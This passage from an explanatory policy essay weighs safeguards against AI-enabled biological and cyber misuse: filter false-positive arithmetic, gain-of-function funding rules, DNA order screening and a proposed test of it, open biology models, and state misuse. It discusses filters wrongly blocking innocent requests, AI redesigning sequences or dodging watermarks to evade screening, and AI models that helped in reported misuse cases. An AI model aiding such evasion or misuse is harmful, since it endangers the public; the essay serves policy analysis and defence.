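Filters can hardly avoid blocking innocent requests when attackers are rare. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious and a filter wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the others, it would block about 1,000 innocent requests for every malicious one it received. Cutting these mistakes by 85 per cent would still leave about 150. Checking a scientist's identity once is usually less disruptive than judging every question in isolation, although it favours people at well-known institutions.

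Rules on the research itself can be more burdensome. The American policy of 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for work that could make pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions have to assess all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, including projects that nobody had thought risky. A broad rule like this can catch a danger that is not on any list, but it takes up time in laboratories that will never do dangerous work.

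DNA screening seems to offer a better trade-off. Most orders are harmless and software can check them quickly, so the burden falls mainly on suppliers and the few customers whose orders need investigation.

### Open models and states

Limits on a company's chatbot do not affect a model that an attacker can run privately, so the Belfer pre-mortem gives distributors and governments a role as well as developers. Specialised biology models are a further problem because they can be small. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times. The viruses infect the bacterium *E. coli*, not people, but the work shows that someone who wants to design a virus may not need a leading chatbot.

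DNA screening still applies in this case, because the supplier sees the order whichever model produced it. But Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles a known one. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a watermark for proteins, which could help identify AI-designed ones, though an attacker could presumably avoid it by using a design tool that adds no watermark. Screening by function is more promising, if NIST can develop reliable tests for it.

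States are harder to restrain because they write the rules and can exempt themselves. A government with its own laboratories doesn't need a commercial DNA supplier. Vaccines and secure software would still limit the damage from a foreign government's attack, but they would do little against leaders who used AI to seize power at home. Preventing that calls for limits on the government itself.

Bengio told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement because each wants the others to follow rules, and he compared this with the management of nuclear risks. The comparison gives reason for optimism about countries' motives, but an AI agreement may be harder to enforce because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find a copied model.

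### Whether any of this has lowered the risk

Nobody has shown that these measures have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The Delphi panel and the biological forecasters gave lower probabilities for a world with more safeguards, but these are opinions about what would happen.

There is better evidence that safeguards sometimes interrupt misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is encouraged by Anthropic's statement that it disrupted each case in its September report and strengthened its defences afterwards. But this is Anthropic's own account, and its models had already helped in several of the cases. Bengio thinks AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them.

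The PHP incident is a more concrete success because defenders learned of the flaws and acted before anyone reported an attack. But the lack of reports could mean that attackers were slow or that victims had not yet noticed.

DNA screening offers the best chance of a test. Researchers could use harmless orders to repeat the MIT study that Amodei cites, before and after the new American policy takes full effect. They could then compare suppliers that serve federally funded laboratories with suppliers that don't. Suppose the share of test orders filled fell from 95 to 20 per cent in the first group and from 95 to 85 per cent in the second. The policy's estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 75 − 10 = 65 percentage points. If the policy also led the second group to screen more carefully, the true effect would be larger.
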